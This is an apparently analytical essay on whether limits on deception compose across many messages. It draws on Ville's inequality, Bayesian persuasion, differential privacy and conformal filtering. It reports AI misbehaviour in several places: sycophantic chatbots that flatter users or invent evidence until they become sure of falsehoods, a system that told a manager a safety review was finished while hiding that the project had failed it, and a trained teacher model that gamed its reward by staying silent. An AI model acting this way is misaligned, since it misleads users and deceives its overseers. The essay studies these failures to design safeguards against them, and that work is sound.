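This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939). Ramdas proves the general version in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, also by stopping at the threshold.

This composition theorem gives the same limit for one message as for a million, provided the listener assigns the right probabilities to every message, given everything that came before. By contrast, separate 1% limits on each round would add up to 100% after a hundred rounds. The theorem holds even if the speaker adapts to the listener's replies, lies, or selects or coordinates her messages.

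| Starting confidence in the falsehood | Ever 90% sure | Ever 99% sure | Ever 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 11% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 44% | 4.0% | 0.40% |

The true chance is often a little lower, because listeners tend to overshoot the threshold. A client of an impartial adviser becomes more than 99% sure that a fund is good once he has heard twelve more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, which puts his odds at about 130 to 1. If the fund is poor, his chance of ever becoming that sure is 1 in 130, or 0.77%.

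The limit applies to each claim separately. A listener who discusses 200 false claims, starting at 50% on each, may on average become 99% sure of two of them. So the guarantee weakens as the number of topics grows, but not as the number of messages grows.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A listener with accurate beliefs may still act as the speaker wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Before each trial, a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

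The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates, out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts all 60. She would have convicted only the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation had revealed the whole truth, and nobody if there had been no investigation.

Her beliefs are right on average, since a 60% chance of being 50% sure of guilt and a 40% chance of being 0% sure average out to 30%. They also move closer to the truth on average, because her mean confidence in guilt falls from 30% to 21% when the defendant is innocent and rises to 50% when the defendant is guilty. An auditor who looked only at average beliefs would find nothing wrong with the prosecutor's policy.

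But her verdicts are no more accurate than before. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With one, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70 cases. The prosecutor has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. The judge may not mind, because she considers the two mistakes equally bad, but the innocent people she convicts are much worse off.

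Ville's inequality does apply here. The judge's starting odds on guilt are 3 to 7, and she convicts once the odds reach 1, so an innocent person's chance of conviction is at most 3/7. The prosecutor's strategy reaches that limit. If the judge convicted only when she was 99% sure, the limit would fall to 0.4%, and the prosecutor could get at most 30.3% of defendants convicted. The theorem therefore gives more protection when listeners need to be surer before they act.

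Sending more messages would not help the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a single signal can produce any distribution of beliefs whose average is the prior, so one report to an informed judge can achieve anything that a series of reports could. The prosecutor's limit is 60% whether he runs one investigation or fifty. Correlation neglect, by contrast, let the analyst described earlier recommend far more poor funds once ten newsletters repeated the recommendation. If the client had known that the newsletters were copies, the analyst would have gained nothing from the repetition.

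Speakers can often gain by persuading. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a speaker can gain whenever the listener would not already do what he wants and a small change in her beliefs would not alter her decision. Unfavourable news then does him no harm, because she was going to refuse anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbyists who fund studies and to sellers who offer free trials.

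### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and validate their opinions. Chandra and colleagues found that a chatbot could mislead even a simulated user who knew how sycophantic bots behave, and they compare this result with the prosecutor's success.

In the 100-round simulation described earlier, the user starts at 50% confidence and voices an opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The bot sees two facts each round, each 60% likely to point to the truth. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, with whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.

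The sycophantic bot supports whatever the user said last, so it isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. One version may invent evidence, while the other reports only true facts. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. They cite a 2025 estimate that π was between 50% and 70% for leading models.

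A naive user assumes that π is zero. With an impartial bot, she almost never becomes certain of the falsehood. With a bot that may invent evidence, she does so more often as π rises, reaching 50% when π is 1. At that point the bot's replies don't depend on the facts, so she is equally likely to become certain of the truth or the falsehood, depending on the opinions she happened to voice early on.

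If the bot reports only true facts, the danger depends on what the listener already believes. Suppose π is 1. When she voices the falsehood, the bot has a true fact that supports it 64% of the time. When she voices the truth, the bot reports a fact that supports the falsehood only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. When she is 50% sure of the falsehood, she therefore hears support for it in 40% of rounds, and her beliefs tend to move towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she hears support for it in more than half the rounds, and her confidence in it tends to grow.

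These probabilities imply that about 15% of naive users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood if the conversation had no time limit. The figure is 50% for a bot that invents evidence and 0.77% for an impartial one.

The informed user in the simulations knows how the bot chooses its replies when it is being sycophantic, but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She begins by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both the claim and π. If the bot agrees with her suspiciously often, she concludes that π is high and gives its replies less weight.

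On average, this works. Users who talk to a very sycophantic bot come to distrust it and stay near 50%, while those who talk to a mostly impartial one learn the truth. At every value of π above zero, false certainty is much rarer among these users than among naive ones. But sycophancy still makes it more common than it would be with an impartial bot.

| User | Bot that may invent evidence | Bot that reports only true facts |
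|---|---|---|
| Naive | Significantly above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Lower, but still significantly above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Significantly above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Significantly above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.2 upwards |

The truthful bot misled informed users more than the bot that invented evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when every reply is true.

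The limits on beliefs suggest another reason. If a user knows that a bot makes everything up, its replies carry no information, so her beliefs cannot change. A truthful bot gives her real evidence, which makes her more likely to become certain of something. She will usually be right, but occasionally the evidence will mislead her. A higher rate of false certainty can therefore accompany a much higher rate of justified certainty.

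### Uncertainty about the speaker

These results are compatible with Ville's inequality, although they seem to conflict with it. The inequality limits the chance of false certainty to 1 in 99 for an informed user who starts at 50%. The explanation for the compatibility is a deduction from the inequality, not one of the paper's findings.

The user doesn't know π, so her predictions are right for a bot whose π was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The limit of 1/99 therefore applies to the average over such bots. For a particular bot, her predictions are slightly wrong, so the odds she gives to a falsehood may grow on average, and her chance of false certainty may exceed 1/99. If it does, the chance must be below 1/99 for some other values of π. The chance can be 5% or more over at most about a fifth of the range of π.

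The published charts are consistent with this. The scale for informed users is marked only up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users, so no value of π produces a rate far above 1/99. An increase can also be statistically significant without taking the rate past this limit. When the user knows that a bot is impartial, its rate is about 0.7% over 100 rounds, and 10,000 conversations per setting are enough to detect an increase of a few tenths of a percentage point.

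Uncertainty about the speaker also raises the limit on the chance of false certainty. If the listener's prior gives probability *w* to the speaker's actual policy, the limit for that speaker is 1/(99*w*). A user who considered only the eleven values of π in the simulations, and thought them equally likely, would have a limit of 11/99, or 11%, for each. The limit stays the same however long the conversation lasts. A listener who thinks a thousand policies are equally likely can still keep her chance of false certainty to about 1% if she treats a claim as settled only once she is 99.999% sure of it.

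The theorem does not protect a listener whose prior gives no weight to the actual policy or to anything close to it. The naive user has such a prior, which is why her rate can reach 50%.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that neither truthful bots nor awareness campaigns will eliminate the problem, and that developers should reduce sycophancy itself. But in their model, informing users helps far more than making the bot truthful. At π = 1, about 15% of naive users still head for false certainty when the bot is restricted to true facts, while the rates for informed users are about 1% or lower.

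A real awareness campaign would probably achieve much less, because the simulated user knows far more than a warning could tell her. She knows that the bot sees exactly two facts, how reliable they are and how a sycophantic bot chooses between them, and she calculates without error. Small gaps in this knowledge can matter a lot, as they did for the client who thought the adviser was choosing from two reports when the adviser had ten. Real people may also fail to discount sycophancy that they notice. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some became more sceptical, but others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it.

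## Does a limit on each message limit the whole conversation?

Ville's inequality protects listeners who know how the speaker chooses messages, but few users of an AI system know how it chooses them. A developer could instead limit how much each message may change a listener's mind, or how far each message may depart from what an honest speaker would have said. Even if both limits are set to the same number, ε, they give very different protection after a thousand messages.

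### Limiting the weight of each message

Suppose no message may multiply or divide the listener's odds on a claim by more than e^ε. The factors multiply, so *k* messages can move the odds by a factor of at most e^(kε). If ε is 0.01, a single message can raise an undecided listener's confidence from 50% to at most 50.25%. But for 1,000 messages the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which is enough to raise it from 50% to 99.995%, or from 1% to more than 99%.

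A speaker reaches this limit with a naive listener if every message moves her belief in the same direction. To do this, he only has to find a thousand weak facts on one side and leave out the rest. An informed listener would give those facts no weight if she knew he could have found a thousand for either side.

The developer could instead cap the total for the conversation, for example at 1 on the scale of natural logarithms. An undecided listener could then never become more than 73% sure of anything. But each of the adviser's 60/40 reports uses 0.405, so the third would exceed the cap. The result of a medical test that is right 99% of the time would use 4.6, so the system could not report it. A user who was 99% sure of a falsehood could become no less than 97% sure of it. The cap restricts teaching as much as misleading, because it limits the size of a change in belief whether or not the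 change is towards the truth.

How much a message influences someone also depends on the person, so a developer who wants to protect everyone has to set the limit for the most easily influenced user. Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that this limit prevents all users from gradually changing their opinions. They propose limiting the average influence over a set of users instead, but the average can stay within the limit even when a few people have been badly misled.

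### Letting speakers earn influence

A budget can avoid some of this drawback if accurate speakers earn a larger one. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes such a scheme for systems that recommend films or articles based on other people's ratings. Some raters are fakes who want to promote a product. The algorithm, called the Influence Limiter, records how much each rating changed the prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, the algorithm calculates whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

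A rater can do no more harm on the next item than the total good he has done so far, plus a small starting allowance. If an attacker can create *n* fake identities and the designer will tolerate total damage of *c*, the allowance is *c*/*n*. The attacker's net damage then never exceeds *c*, however many ratings he submits. This rule limits damage over the whole series of ratings, and honest raters can still become influential.

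The limit also makes the algorithm ignore some good information from every new rater. An informed rater looks like a random guesser until he has rated many items, so a system that limits guessers has to limit him too. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per rater grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, and that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case.

The scheme works only if the truth becomes known regularly. The adviser's client learns whether the fund was good only after he has bought it, so the adviser could earn no credit during the fifty conversations and would have to stay within her starting allowance. The limit is also on net damage, so a speaker could earn credit by giving good advice on a hundred small matters and use it up by misleading the listener on one large one. The algorithm counts only the immediate effect of a rating, and Resnick and Sami leave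 open how to deal with a rater who distorts later predictions.

### Comparing the system with an honest speaker

The other kind of limit leaves the listener out of the definition. It compares the system with a reference speaker, a speaker assumed to be honest. For every conversation so far and every possible next message *m*, it requires that

> Pr[system sends m] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference speaker sends m]

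and the same with the two speakers exchanged. This is the definition of differential privacy with two speakers in place of two databases, so the composition theorems apply directly. The user may adapt her questions to the answers. Given the same conversation so far, she is equally likely to send any particular reply whichever speaker she is talking to, so the probabilities of her replies cancel out of the ratio.

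With ε = 0.01, 1,000 messages and a failure probability δ of one in a million, the 2010 formula gives a total ε of about 1.8. The probability of any outcome of the conversation is therefore at most about six times what it would have been with the reference speaker, plus one in a million. If the reference speaker would leave one user in 10,000 certain of some falsehood, the system would leave at most about six in 10,000.

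| Messages | Limit on weight: the listener's odds change by a factor of at most | Reference speaker: an outcome becomes more likely by a factor of at most (plus δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 520 |

The totals differ because a thousand small pushes can all go in the same direction, while departures from a reference speaker mostly cancel out, as privacy losses do.

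The limit leaves an adviser little room to favour good reports. For a poor fund, an adviser who chooses a report by tossing a coin mentions a favourable one 40% of the time. With ε = 0.01, another adviser could raise this to at most 40.4%. Over 1,000 conversations, she would mention about 404 favourable reports instead of 400, a smaller difference than the chance variation in the coin-tosser's total, which is typically about 15 in either direction. The selective adviser's 64% is far outside the limit. The limit doesn't weaken each report as evidence, so a client whose adviser stays within it can still become as sure of the truth as the evidence allows.

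A listener's final belief and his decisions are both post-processing of the transcript, so this guarantee covers naive and biased listeners as well as informed ones, and it also limits how often he buys the fund. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) uses the same reasoning to design an audit that holds for any user and requires no access to users' data or decisions.

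The guarantee is weak for outcomes that are already common. If the reference speaker misleads 20% of users, multiplying by 5.8 gives a bound above 100%, which rules nothing out. Applying the limit to the 80% who are not misled gives a better bound, because their share can shrink by at most a factor of 5.8, to about 14%. The system could still mislead up to 86% of users.

### Baseline feeds

*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes a rule with a similar structure for social media. The feed that a platform selects for a user would have to be close to her baseline feed, which is what she would see without the platform's selection (for example, posts from the accounts she follows, newest first). The two feeds could contain different posts, as long as they would lead to similar decisions.

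To check this, an auditor obtains both feeds for an invented user and shuffles them to hide which is which. The auditor then estimates what kind of process would have produced each feed and tests whether the two processes could be the same. The platform fails if the test finds a significant difference.

Passing such a test on each small sample does not guarantee passing it on all the samples combined. Suppose 40% of the posts in the baseline feed favour a certain candidate, compared with 50% in the platform's feed. With ten posts in each feed, the test would rarely detect the difference. With 1,000 posts in each, the difference would be about 4.5 times the standard error, and the test would almost always detect it. A platform could therefore pass every day and still move its users steadily in one direction over a hundred days. A limit on ε avoids this because it restricts the difference itself,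 not just whether one sample is enough to detect it.

Huleihel and Refael criticise one-time audits for a related reason, since a platform could comply only on the day of the test. Their audit follows feeds over a chosen period and allows each item to depend on the one before.

None of these works states a composition theorem for deception. The reference-speaker guarantee is deduced from the privacy theorems, and its value depends on whether developers can find a suitable speaker and measure how far the system departs from that speaker.

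### The average departure

Developers of language models already measure how far one model departs from another, but they usually measure an average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to an output, and averages it over the first model's outputs. Steinke notes that in differential privacy, this divergence is the average privacy loss.

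It also has a simple composition rule. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its messages, so its logarithm is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Therefore

> KL(transcript) = average of [KL(message 1) + KL(message 2, given the conversation so far) + …]

where the average is over the conversations that the system produces. This chain rule is exact, and the messages need not be independent. If every message has a divergence of at most *d* after every possible history, *k* messages have at most *kd*. With a ratio limit of ε = 0.01, the divergence per message is at most ε²/2, or 0.00005, and for 1,000 messages it is at most 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, no outcome can then become more than 16 percentage points more likely.

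The average is much less reassuring for rare outcomes. Suppose the reference speaker would persuade a user to stop taking essential medicine in one conversation in a million. A total divergence of 0.05 allows a system that otherwise behaves like the reference speaker to do this in about 0.64% of conversations, which is 6,400 times as often. The limit on ratios allows at most about seven in a million. Steinke likewise argues that, for privacy, KL divergence is not sensitive enough to improbable but harmful events.

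Vyas and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence protects against rare outcomes if the loss almost always stays close to its average. A system whose divergence all comes from one conversation in 150 does not meet that condition.

### Choosing the reference speaker

A limit on divergence from a reference speaker passes closure whoever that speaker is, but its adequacy depends on the speaker. If the reference speaker flatters users, the system may flatter them too. Cen and colleagues accept that their own proposal has this limitation, because the baseline feed of someone who enjoys conspiracy theories will include them. An honest reference speaker can also mislead by bad luck, for example when an impartial adviser draws a long run of favourable reports.

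The reference speaker must also have the information that the system has. The system that told a manager that a safety review was finished didn't mention that her project had failed it. A reference speaker that didn't know about the failure would give the same answer, so the system would pass. For the adviser, a suitable reference speaker would see the same two reports before each conversation and toss a coin to choose between them.

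An obvious candidate is the base model from which developers train a chatbot, because training often penalises departure from it already. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best policy under this objective satisfies

> Pr[trained model gives reply y] ∝ Pr[base model gives reply y] × e^(reward of y / β)

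Suppose a base model is equally likely to agree or disagree with a user, and agreement gets a reward of 1 while disagreement gets 0. If β is 0.1, the best policy agrees about 22,000 times as often as it disagrees. To keep every reply within ε = 0.01, the developer could set β to 100, but the model would then agree 50.25% of the time, so the training would have almost no effect. The penalty has the right form, but a developer who wants the reward to change the model's behaviour can't make the limit that tight.

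A base model is also only an imitation of the people who wrote its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitation of a trusted person does not mean staying close to that person. Suppose an honest speaker never lies, but an imitation of her lies once in 1,000 messages because its training data did not quite rule out lying. The divergence of the honest speaker from the imitation is only 0.001. A system that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the honest speaker is infinite, because it sometimes lies and she never does.

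They tested this with Mixtral, an older open model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers limited the trained teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20. The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then often sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and so scored better than negative ones. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few empty messages, and later ones added very little.

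A total divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the trained teacher probably differed more from real people than from the model that imitates them. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total, the divergence per token fell, but the teacher was silent at least as often, and more often with the limit of 20. They therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. A per-token limit has a similar weakness to the belief-misalignment score, which a speaker could keep low by talking for longer.

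The experiment used one artificial task, and its limits were loose compared with the 0.05 calculated above for a thousand messages. Under a limit that small, a teacher could have switched to silence in at most a small fraction of conversations.

### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend a more cautious imitation as the reference speaker, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper uses several plausible models of the person it copies, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. If the models assign different probabilities, these lowest values add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

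With high probability, this imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. When that holds, any system whose divergence from the imitator stays within a budget also diverges from the person by no more than that budget. Anything that would be unlikely with the person in charge also has a limited probability with the imitator in charge, over a single lifetime without restarts.

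In a toy example, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. A client would leave if his recommendations clearly stopped matching his tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

The agent in this example had to be one of about half a million candidates that the imitator considered from the start. Nobody knows how to run the method efficiently for something as complex as an honest adviser, and Cohen and colleagues say that no leading language model has been trained this way.

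### When nobody knows which model is honest

A developer might have several models and reason to think that most are honest, without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine such models without having to identify the safe ones. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws a reply from it and works out how probable the reply is under every model. If *s* of the models are safe, it accepts the reply with probability

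> average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities

If it rejects *R* replies in a row, it abstains.

Suppose that two of three models are honest, and that the third deliberately gives a certain misleading reply with probability 10%. The honest models each give this reply with probability 0.1%. The ratio is 0.001/0.034, so the algorithm accepts the reply only 3% of the time it comes up. It always accepts a reply that all three models give with equal probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of any set of unsafe replies is at most *R* times its average probability under the *s* safest models.

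They point out that the bound applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't cover harms that arise from several interactions. The bound also weakens quickly over a conversation, because the factors for each message multiply. Suppose the reference speaker has a randomly chosen honest model write each message. With *R* = 10, the algorithm can make a particular reply ten times as likely as this speaker would, so after ten messages the combined factor can reach ten billion. A limit of ε = 0.01 allows a factor of only 1.01 per message.

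### Measuring the difference in a language model

A language model gives a probability to each token in turn, and the product of these is the probability of the whole message. A developer with access to both models can therefore calculate the ratio for any message the system has sent, but cannot check every message it could have sent because there are far too many.

She could enforce a limit instead of checking for it. A filter could compare the two probabilities for each message the system proposes and reject the message if their ratio is too high. Rejecting some messages makes the others more likely, so she would have to allow for that when setting the limit.

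A harder problem is that the ratio compares wording. "The fund lost money last year" and "last year, the fund made a loss" mean the same thing, but two honest models may give them very different probabilities. Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may overlap very little, as Vyas and colleagues had shown in earlier experiments. Two honest models with different styles could break a limit of 0.01 in their first sentence.

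Comparing meanings would be fairer. A judge model could sort messages by what they tell the client, and the developer could compare how often the two speakers send each type. Merging messages into types cannot increase the divergence, so an honest system could meet the limit more easily. But the guarantee would cover only listeners who react to the type of message and not to its wording. Many forms of manipulation, such as flattery or a false tone of urgency, work through the wording.

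### When the budget runs out

A designer of differentially private analyses can divide a total privacy budget ε among them in advance. A developer can't divide a conversation's total limit on deception among its messages in the same way, because a conversation has no fixed length.

She could instead track the actual ratios. After each message, the system adds the logarithm of that message's ratio to the user's running total. The total falls whenever the reference speaker was more likely to send the message than the system was. Just before the total reaches 1.8, the reference speaker takes over. The ratio for each message is then exactly 1, so no transcript can be more than about six times as likely as it would be with the reference speaker alone. This bound holds for a conversation of any length, with no probability of failure.

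If the system uses its full allowance of 0.01 on every message, the budget lasts about 36,000 messages on average, or two years at 50 messages a day. The ledger has to carry over between a user's conversations, because starting a new ledger for each one would restore the whole budget.

The developer also needs a reference speaker that can take over at any moment. She could use such a speaker from the start, so the arrangement makes sense only if the speaker is slower, more expensive or less capable than the system, as a human expert or a small, carefully audited model might be.

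Kalai and colleagues' algorithm abstains when it can't find agreement, and they count abstention as safe. That is reasonable for a program with a hidden flaw, but silence can also deceive. If an adviser says nothing whenever a report is unfavourable, her client hears only the good news. The reference-speaker guarantee therefore has to count silence as a message with its own probability. A system that stops talking when its budget runs out breaks the limit, because the reference speaker would have continued.

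## Which honesty guarantees cover a whole sequence of answers?

A limit on how far a speaker diverges from a reference speaker applies first to single messages and then extends to the conversation. Statisticians and computer scientists have also developed guarantees that cover a whole sequence directly. Some limit the number of wrong answers. Others ensure that true answers about a sample don't mislead anyone about the population, or that a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen.

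### Error rates

If a system gets each answer right with probability 95% and its errors are independent, it gets 100 answers all right with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This figure can be very different if the errors are dependent. With the same 95% accuracy per answer, the probability is 95% if the system is either right about everything or wrong about everything, and zero if it makes exactly one error in every 20 answers.

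Dividing the tolerated error among the answers, as the developer with fifty answers did earlier, works no matter how errors in different answers depend on one another. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. The system then has to withhold every claim whose estimated chance of error is too high, which may be most of them.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of false claims among those a researcher asserts. A researcher might test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. If her test passes 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, she asserts 125 claims, of which 45 (36%) are false. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure tightens the test until the average share is within a chosen limit, such as 10%. Because it tolerates some errors, it lets through more true claims than the Bonferroni correction.

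A limit on the false discovery rate in each conversation may not hold across many conversations. For example, a system might make one true claim in each of 90% of its conversations and 100 false claims in each of the other 10%. Its false discovery rate, the average share of claims in a conversation that are false, is 10%. But ten conversations contain, on average, nine true claims and 100 false ones, so about 92% of all its claims are false.

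A researcher can avoid this by running one procedure over the whole series. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, she starts with a small allowance for error, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each claim that passes. This limits, roughly, the average number of false claims divided by the average number of claims. In the example, that ratio is 92% even for a single conversation, so the system would fail immediately.

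*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies a 10% limit on the false discovery rate to AI agents that search for behaviours of another language model. It measures evidence with e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 if a claim is false. If an informed listener starts from even odds, the odds they give to a falsehood also average at most 1. With 100 candidate behaviours, the agent needs an e-value of at least 1,000 to report a single behaviour, or at least 100 for each to report ten.

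### Filtering a language model's claims

These procedures need a test with a known error rate for every claim, and a language model's statements have no such test built in. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, a way to construct one. According to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), the method splits each response into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The developer first runs it on questions with known answers and records the highest score given to a false claim in each response.

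Suppose she has 99 such questions and wants a 90% guarantee. She sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as her threshold. In later responses, she deletes every claim that scores below it. If a new question is of the same kind as the others, the score of its most convincing false claim is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the old scores. So 90% of the time that score falls below the threshold, and all the false claims in the response are deleted.

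This guarantee covers one new response. If errors were independent, twenty such responses would all be free of false claims only 12% of the time. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes that the new question must also be exchangeable with the old ones. This means that the order of the questions makes no statistical difference. In a conversation, the user chooses questions based on earlier answers, so this condition may not hold.

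The 90% is also an average over questions. If nine questions in ten are easy and the system answers 95% of those correctly, it can fail on more than half of the hard ones and still meet the guarantee. Someone who asked only hard questions would then get much less than 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) adapts the threshold to the prompt but guarantees only that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct one.

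If the filter deletes the second step of a proof, the third may no longer follow. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that keeps the remaining steps coherent, but the extension assumes that someone knows the true logical dependencies between steps. The filter may also delete a correct warning because the model gave it low confidence. It would also let through all fifty of the adviser's statements about the fund, because they are true.

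### True answers that mislead an analyst

An analyst's own questions can mislead her in a similar way, even when the answerer doesn't intend to deceive her. Researchers usually want to learn about a population but have data only on a sample. Each answer can be exactly right for the sample and close to right for the population, and the analyst's final conclusion can still be badly wrong.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). We can think of their data points as 20,000 customers, split into two halves. Each customer has 10,000 attributes, all pure noise, and a coin toss decides whether the customer buys a product, so nobody can predict these purchases with better than 50% accuracy.

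The analyst asks how strongly each attribute correlates with purchases. She keeps an attribute if its correlation has the same sign in both halves of the customers and is larger in each than 0.01, the typical size of a chance correlation. About 5% of the attributes, or roughly 500, pass by luck. She combines these in a simple classifier, asks how accurate it is on the second half, and gets an answer of over 63%.

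Each correlation was only slightly off. An attribute that passes has an average correlation of about 0.015 in the second half, when the true value is zero. But the analyst chose the sign of each attribute in her classifier to match its correlation, so these small errors add up instead of cancelling, and over 500 attributes they total about 7.6. The random variation in a customer's score does partly cancel, so its standard deviation grows only to √500, or 22.4. Luck therefore shifts the score by a third of a standard deviation toward the right answer, which makes the classifier right 63% of the time on those customers.

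The last question causes the damage because the analyst built it from the earlier answers. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) quantify this effect in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*. With *k* questions fixed in advance and a sample of *n* people, the largest error grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). If the analyst can ask even one more round of questions after seeing some answers, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k* / *n*).

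Correcting for many claims doesn't solve this problem. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that sequential methods for controlling false discoveries need each test to remain valid regardless of earlier results. The analyst's last test doesn't meet this condition because she designed it around chance patterns in the same data.

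### Private answers stay true

Dwork and colleagues proved that differential privacy, the limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, prevents this kind of error. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, gave a sharper version of the theorem:

> If a mechanism's answers are differentially private and close to the truth about the sample, then with high probability they are all close to the truth about the population, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

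More exactly, suppose the whole series of answers is (α, αβ)-differentially private, and all the answers are within α of the sample's true values except with probability αβ. Then all the answers are within a constant multiple of α of the population's true values, except with probability at most a constant multiple of β.

By Bayes' rule, the answers change the probability of a particular sample by the same factor as that sample changes the probability of the answers. Privacy keeps this factor close to 1 for most samples, so the answers reveal little about who was included. The analyst's next question depends on the sample only through those answers, so it is almost as if the researchers had drawn the sample after she chose the question.

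The composition theorem for privacy determines how much data this takes. The whole series of answers has a privacy budget of about α, and because privacy losses partly cancel out, each of the *k* answers can use about α/√*k*. One person can change an average over *n* people by at most 1/*n*, so hiding one person's data requires noise of about √*k*/(α*n*). The noise must not exceed α, so *n* has to be at least about √*k*/α².

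This table shows roughly how many people the sample needs for an error of at most 0.05. It uses the growth rates from Bassily and colleagues and leaves out constants and smaller factors, so only the comparisons are meaningful.

| Questions | Fixed in advance, exact answers | Adaptive, exact answers | Adaptive, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,800 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 4 million | 40,000 |
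| 1 million | 5,500 | 400 million | 400,000 |

In the example with random attributes, the same rule gives an error of about 0.1 for 10,000 people and 10,000 questions. The noise is then about ten times as large as the chance correlations. The analyst still selects some attributes, but her choice depends on the noise, so her classifier does little better than 50% on the sample.

A more efficient method, the reusable holdout, answers most questions from the first half of the data. It checks each answer against the second half and, if the two differ by more than a threshold, reports the second half's answer with noise added. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was off by up to 0.04 instead of more than 0.13. In another experiment, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

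Giving short answers also reduces the risk of misleading an analyst, even without added noise. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so they can lead her to at most 1,024 different next questions. If the sample has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a misleading answer to any fixed question, the chance for the question she actually asks is at most about one in a million. Each further yes-or-no answer can double that risk.

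Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about *n*² adaptive questions from a sample of *n* people. In this result, the questions come from an adversary who knows the true population and tries to make the answers fail. For 10,000 people, *n*² is 100 million, but this figure leaves out the dependence on the tolerated error. The rule above allowed only 10,000 questions at an error of 0.1. Slower methods can answer exponentially many questions, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

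### The nearest thing to a composition theorem

This is the closest any proved result comes to a composition theorem for "does not mislead". It passes closure because the privacy losses of the answers add up in a known way, even if the questions are adaptive. It largely passes adequacy because the conclusion concerns the truth about the population and not just the form of the answers. Earlier measures of an algorithm's stability failed closure because, as Dwork and colleagues note, running several stable algorithms in sequence, each depending on the last, could produce an unstable procedure.

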